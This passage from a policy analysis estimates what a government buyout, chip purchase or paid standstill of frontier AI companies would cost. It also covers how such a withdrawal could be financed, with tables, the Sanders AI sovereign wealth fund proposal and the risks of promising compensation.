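| With $240 billion of lost tax | 10% | 16% | 37% |
| With a crisis like that of 2007–2009 | 18% | 24% | 45% |

The last row somewhat overstates borrowing in the first year, because the deficit took two years to rise that far. Even so, a $1 trillion buyout followed by a financial crisis would require more borrowing than a $3 trillion buyout without one. A government that paid owners too little to keep their lenders solvent could end up borrowing more than if it had paid enough.

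### Safe-haven demand and central-bank purchases

In most crises, investors sell shares and buy government bonds, which lowers the government's borrowing costs just as it needs to borrow. Ten-year Treasury yields fell from about 4% to nearly 2% in the last months of 2008. There are signs of the same effect in 2026. Thirty-year yields fell from 5.664% on October 5 to 5.295% on November 23, and Pringle names the fall in AI shares over the same period as one of the causes. The Federal Reserve's firm statements on inflation were another, so only part of the 0.37-point drop is evidence of safe-haven demand.

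A withdrawal would also remove a large competitor for savings. Ma lists the hyperscalers' spending among the reasons that yields rose in 2026. Analysts expect the five largest to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, perhaps $950 billion of it on AI. If they stopped spending on AI, they would need to borrow less and have more cash to invest. That $950 billion is close to the $1 trillion test bill, so the government might then borrow the money at little or no extra cost.

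Investors do not always buy Treasury bonds in a crisis, though. In April 2025, after President Trump announced large tariffs, American shares and bonds fell together, apparently because investors doubted the policy itself. They might also doubt a government that had just closed one of the country's most valuable industries and could not say what it would owe.

The Federal Reserve could push yields down by buying bonds, as it did in 2020. It pays for them by creating reserves, which are deposits that banks hold at the Federal Reserve and that earn a short-term interest rate. The government as a whole then in effect owes short-term debt instead of long-term debt, so it gains time but still pays interest. Buying $3 trillion of bonds with inflation at 4% would also work against the rate rises the Federal Reserve was preparing. If the withdrawal caused a slump, inflation would probably fall and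 the conflict would ease. If it mainly made goods and services more expensive to produce, inflation could stay high, and the Federal Reserve would have to choose between lowering yields and fighting inflation. The Bank of England faced the same conflict in 2022 and kept its purchases small, announced an end date and sold the bonds within months.

### Ireland and China

Ireland's data centers used about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 0.8 gigawatts. Building that much AI capacity would cost $35 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt. That cost is an upper limit, because most Irish data centers are older and do ordinary work. The $35 billion is about a tenth of Ireland's national income, excluding multinational companies' profits, so it would burden Ireland about as much as a $3 trillion bill would the United States.

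Ireland entered 2025 with a budget surplus and moderate debt, and could probably borrow that sum, though it has no currency of its own and would depend on the European Central Bank to buy its bonds in a crisis. The greater risk is to its tax receipts. Corporation tax brought in about €28 billion in 2024, excluding a one-off payment from Apple, which was more than a quarter of all tax revenue. Three companies, thought to include Apple and Microsoft, paid roughly two-fifths of that €28 billion. If the US government gave the order, Ireland could lose much of its corporation tax revenue without having made the decision or having any claim to compensation.

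China would have a small equipment bill. Its companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing. If that computing cost the same per unit as elsewhere, their AI data centers would be worth about $54 billion to $61 billion, or 0.3% of Chinese output. Paying for the business value of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would add much more, but their owners have little prospect of forcing the state to do so. China's government owns the largest banks and restricts the movement of money abroad, so it could direct lenders to buy its bonds. Its ten-year debt yielded less than 2% in 2025. By the IMF's broad measure, which includes borrowing by companies that local governments control, Chinese public debt already exceeds a year's output. That debt would limit a bailout of the whole technology industry far more than it would limit a payment for the chips.

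## Choosing what to buy and how to pay for it

A government that can't raise $3 trillion in a few weeks could buy less than the whole industry, or pay more slowly. It could buy the AI companies, buy only the chips, or pay for a standstill, in which the owners keep their property but leave it switched off for an agreed time.

### Companies, chips or time

Buying Anthropic and OpenAI would cost $2.5 trillion to $3.2 trillion at the earlier valuations. The government would then control the model weights and could lock them away. It would also take on the companies' debts and contracts, including Anthropic's minimum payments of $276 billion to three cloud companies. Google's and Meta's laboratories have no shares of their own, so the government would have to either split them from their parent companies first or buy the parents too, including their large advertising businesses.

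The chips and other equipment that frontier companies use are worth $290 billion to $360 billion. Selling them would leave the companies with their models, their staff and, in many cases, enough money to rent replacements. If the government bought half the world's stock, it would hold about 21 million H100-equivalents. Owners worldwide added about 26 million in 2026, and at that pace suppliers could replace what the government bought in about ten months. The purchase would therefore work only alongside a ban on buying more chips.

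A standstill is the easiest of the three to reverse, which suits a government that doesn't yet know how serious the danger is. But everything needed to restart stays in place, so inspectors would have to check that the chips were off. The United States has already imposed a brief, partial stop. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were offline worldwide for most of June 2026 under the first American export controls on an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Anthropic still made an operating profit that quarter, but it had other models to sell, which it wouldn't have in a full standstill.

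### The price of one idle year

Payment for a year's standstill has to cover both the value an idle server loses through aging and the profit its owner forgoes. The hypothetical server would earn $150,000 in its first year. Of that, $113,000 would make up for its lost value, and the other $37,000 would be profit, a 10% return on the server's value.

The owner pays interest on its debts out of the same income, so a government that replaces all of that income shouldn't also cover the debt payments. A government short of money could cover only the debt payments. If lenders had financed $200 billion of frontier data centers at 7% interest, with repayment over five years, that would cost $49 billion a year. This would protect the lenders but leave shareholders with the remaining losses.

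Lost profit is a poor basis for paying the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025. A payment based on this year's profit would give them nothing, but they would still need to keep their staff. Anthropic's non-compute costs are about $22 billion a year, excluding its donation charge. If OpenAI's costs split the same way, its non-compute costs are about $30 billion.

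Their shareholders would also wait a year longer for all future profits, which would reduce each company's value by 9% at a discount rate of 10%.

| One-year standstill in scenario A ($bn) | Six-year equipment life | Three-year equipment life |
|---|---|---|
| Aging of chips and other equipment | 71 | 136 |
| Aging of buildings, power and cooling | 12 | 12 |
| Data-center owners' lost profit | 58 | 51 |
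| Anthropic's and OpenAI's costs other than compute | 52 | 52 |
| One year's delay to their future profits | 227 | 289 |
| Total | 420 | 540 |

The equipment cost about $430 billion new, and it loses either a sixth or nearly a third of that in a year, depending on its useful life. The owners' profit is 10% of what their data centers are worth. The left column uses the lower valuation of the two AI companies, and the right column uses the higher one. The table assumes that the order or the government releases the AI companies from their rent for the year, since the government already pays their landlords.

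The total is about a seventh of what scenario A would cost at market value. Without the payment for delayed profits, it falls to between $190 billion and $250 billion, enough to keep most of the companies in business but not to compensate their shareholders fully. The 9% figure holds only if competitors stop too. If open-weight developers kept working, the owners would ask for far more to make up for the customers they lost.

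Repeating the standstill eventually costs more than buying. In today's money, two years of standstill cost $260,000 for the server, and three cost $373,000, which is its full price. A government that bought the server could resell it to a weather forecaster for $99,000, so buying costs a net $274,000, less than three years of standstill. For all the data centers in scenario A, buying becomes cheaper in the second year if chips age fast and resell well, and in the fifth if they age slowly and resell badly.

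For the AI companies the crossover comes much later:

cost of *n* idle years = company value × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1^*n*) + yearly running costs

The first part never exceeds the company's full value, but the government pays the running costs every year. With data centers included, standstills in scenario A would cost more than buying after 15 to 20 years. Few governments would plan that far ahead, and the companies would have few prospects left after such a long pause. So a government that expects the ban to last more than a few years should buy the chips early. It loses less by waiting to buy the companies than by waiting to buy the chips.

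### Five ways to pay

| Method | Who carries the main risk | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Taxpayers, who have overpaid if the danger proves small | The Treasury has to sell the debt in a bad week |
| Government bonds given to owners | Owners, if inflation or interest rates rise | Owners who need cash all sell at once |
| Installments | Owners, who depend on later Congresses | Lenders fail before the money arrives |
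| Payments that depend on whether the ban is lifted | Both sides | Money influences the decision to lift the ban |
| A levy on the firms that remain | Those firms and their customers | The firms earn too little to pay it |

Paying owners in bonds spares the government from finding outside buyers, but the bonds' interest rate matters as much as their face value. With thirty-year yields at 5.3%, an owner who received a $100 thirty-year bond paying 3% could sell it for only about $66. An American court that ruled the buyout a taking would probably look at what the bonds would sell for, so the government would save little by offering a low rate.

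Installments can hide a cut in the same way. At a 5% discount rate, $1 trillion paid as $100 billion a year for ten years, without interest, is worth $772 billion today. A company with heavy debts might not last long enough to collect all the payments. To avoid this, the government could pay lenders in cash and shareholders in bonds or installments, because a lender's failure is more likely than a shareholder's loss to bring down other firms.

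The government could make part of the payment depend on how long the ban lasts, to avoid paying for a permanent loss that turns out to be temporary. On a $3 trillion bill, it might pay half at once and the rest only if the ban were still in place after five years. But a later government would then save $1.5 trillion by declaring AI safe and lifting the ban in the fourth year. If the government instead paid everything at once and let owners buy their companies back when the ban ended, the owners would press for an early end. An independent body could decide when to lift the ban, though the government and the owners would still lobby it.

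The American tobacco buyout used a levy, but it cost a hundredth as much as the smallest test bill. To repay $1 trillion over ten years at 5% interest, a levy would have to raise $130 billion a year. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft together earn about $133 billion a year after tax, and a withdrawal would reduce that. The three companies would also be paying into a fund that compensated them for their own chips. In scenarios B and C, hardly any AI business would remain to tax. A levy could plausibly cover inspections of idle data centers, or part of the bill for equipment, but not the value of the AI companies.

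### Stakes that cost no cash

Several politicians and executives proposed in 2026 that the government take shares in AI companies without buying them. A government that already owned part of the industry would have fewer private owners to compensate, although nobody designed these plans as payment for a withdrawal.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the largest of them on June 18. His bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in new shares, that would give the government 50% of each company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, halving every existing owner's stake. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Companies such as Alphabet would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, according to the bill's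 summary.

The shares would go into a public fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Because the fund would hold half the shares, that implies the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, more than the $7 trillion to $12 trillion estimated here for scenario C, perhaps because the bill covers more firms. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. The cloud, chip and advertising businesses valued earlier earn about $380 billion a year after tax. Even if they paid out all of it, the fund would receive only $190 billion, so it would have to sell shares or pay out less.

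If the bill became law and a withdrawal followed, compensating the private owners of Anthropic and OpenAI at market value would cost about $1.25 trillion to $1.6 trillion, half of what it would cost without the bill. The public would lose the other half through its fund. Sanders's office points out that if AI companies fell in value, the companies would bear the loss, not the federal government. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to expect a yearly check would still lose it.

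The fund might also bring about a standstill without paying for one, if its directors refused to approve new training runs. Half the votes are enough to block a decision, though not to force one, and the bill lets the fund's directors put public safety ahead of the company's profits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that a business run against its own financial interests can't stay profitable, so the fund would fail. In an emergency, that failure might be acceptable. The bill also forbids using the fund to rescue insolvent firms, so the fund couldn't help lenders ruined by a withdrawal.

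Whether the Constitution allows such a tax is disputed. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose work inspired the bill, rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. A court might not extend that ruling to a tax that takes half the votes in a company. If it held that the Takings Clause applies, as the legal blog the Volokh Conspiracy argues, the government would owe trillions of dollars for shares it had expected to get for free.

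OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a much smaller stake of 5%, with every leading American AI company contributing the same share. Tom's Hardware valued OpenAI's 5% at $42.6 billion in the summer, and it would be worth about $63 billion at the November valuation. A 5% stake would reduce a compensation bill by only a twentieth. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Some investors dismissed the idea as a publicity stunt. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation and their own struggle to make a profit.

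President Trump prefers voluntary deals. The federal government has taken stakes in 41 companies during his second term (Picchi, 2026, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*), and in December he was considering a stake in Nvidia. Since Nvidia accounts for about half the cost of scenario C, each 1% of its data-center business that the government acquired for free would reduce that cost by $36 billion to $60 billion.

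Companies may not enter a "voluntary" agreement freely. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes court papers about the 9.9% stake that Intel gave the government in 2025. A government lawyer had warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A government could press AI companies into a cheap standstill in the same way, and in an emergency that would be faster than passing a law. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this administration or the next could undo a stake that exists only by contract, and companies might later sue over a deal they had signed under pressure.

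All these plans would give the government a reason to keep AI running, because it would profit from it. For a withdrawal, this is the most important objection. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders compare the proposed fund to Norway's, which owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that dependence on those companies has held back Norway's climate policy, and they would rather tax AI and build competing public models. Even a small stake could have this effect. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which the government would lose by closing the company.

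Critics on the right object to government control itself. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that ownership would fuse corporate and government power and give officials a tool for surveillance and censorship (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). In a withdrawal, the equivalent danger is that the government would keep using the models after taking them from the public. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that Sanders's tax would probably reach well beyond the leading firms. R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* rejects the milder versions too.

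Schneier and Nathan Sanders do support a takeover in one case, if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote on Schneier on Security in August 2026 that the government should then turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility, with no golden parachute for investors or executives. The price could be low because the companies would already have lost most of their market value. But Anthropic's shares were near a record in early December, so investors were far from abandoning the company. The plan would also keep the models in use rather than withdraw them. Its split between research and computing could still be useful, because a government could idle the computers and keep researchers working on safety. Some of those researchers would probably leave, though, because the plan would cut the highest salaries to civil-service levels.

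### A public cloud from idle data centers

Ramzanali proposes that the government buy data centers cheaply from owners that go bankrupt in an AI crash. National laboratories and state computing centers would run the data centers as a "public cloud", renting or giving computing power to researchers and others. He warns public bidders not to push up the price of assets that few others want.

After a withdrawal, the government could reuse the chips for a public cloud only in scenario A. The cloud could run weather models, medical research and small AI models, as long as nobody used it to train a frontier model. In scenarios B and C, the government could reuse only the buildings and power connections, with other kinds of computers. Even in scenario A, researchers could use only a small part of the world's idle chips, and a public cloud large enough to use the rest could train a frontier model.

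Fire-sale prices would save the government less than they would in a crash. Suppose it bought the hypothetical server for its salvage value of $99,000 and also paid the owner $274,000 for the stranded value, for a total of $373,000. If it paid only $50,000 for the server, the owner's loss would rise by $49,000, and so would the compensation, leaving the total unchanged. A lower price saves money only if the government doesn't have to compensate the owner for the difference. Leasing avoids having to set a sale price, and Ramzanali mentions a program in which companies would lease spare computing to government systems. The rent would also reduce the compensation owed for a standstill.

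### What a year's delay costs

Waiting makes the equipment more expensive to buy out, because companies are adding to it faster than it depreciates. The table shows the five hyperscalers' AI assets if they invest as much as analysts expect in 2027.

| Five hyperscalers' AI assets ($bn) | Six-year equipment life | Three-year equipment life |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the end of 2026 | 866 | 764 |
| Planned AI investment in 2027 | +950 | +950 |
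| Depreciation during 2027 | −183 | −332 |
| Value at the end of 2027 | 1,633 | 1,382 |

Each week of delay therefore raises the cost by $12 billion to $15 billion. If the companies stopped investing at the end of 2026, the same assets would lose $124 billion to $221 billion of value over the following year. A government that isn't ready to order a withdrawal could make a later one much cheaper by halting new purchases first, although Nvidia and its suppliers would bear most of the cost of the halt.

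The AI companies' value is harder to project. If shareholders earn the 10% a year that the earlier estimates assume, a year's delay would add between $250 billion and $320 billion to the price. A crash could lower the price instead, but investors already allow for that possibility, so waiting for one isn't a reliable way to save money.

Promising compensation early can also raise the cost of a buyout. In the earlier example, a landlord spends $100 on chips that will earn $130 in rent if AI continues and sell for $30 if it doesn't. With a 50% chance of an uncompensated ban, the chips are worth $80 on average, so the landlord won't buy them. If the government promises to cover the whole loss, they are worth $130 whether or not there is a ban. Even if it promises to repay only the unrecovered cost, they are worth $115 on average, so the landlord buys them and the government has more chips to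 pay compensation for if it bans AI.

The promise makes no difference when a ban looks unlikely. At a 20% chance of a ban, the chips are worth $110 to the landlord, who would buy them without any compensation. In this example, the promise starts to affect the landlord's decision at a 30% chance. A promise therefore attracts the most extra investment when the danger has become obvious, which is also when a government is most likely to make one.

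One remedy is for the government to promise compensation for only part of the loss. If the chance of a ban were 50%, the landlord would still be unwilling to buy if the promise covered less than 40% of the loss. The government could also limit the promise to assets that owners held on the day of the announcement. If it named a later date, companies would rush to buy before then. A court that found a taking could still order payment for newer chips, but their owners would find it harder to argue that the ban had upset their expectations, because they had bought the chips after a public warning.
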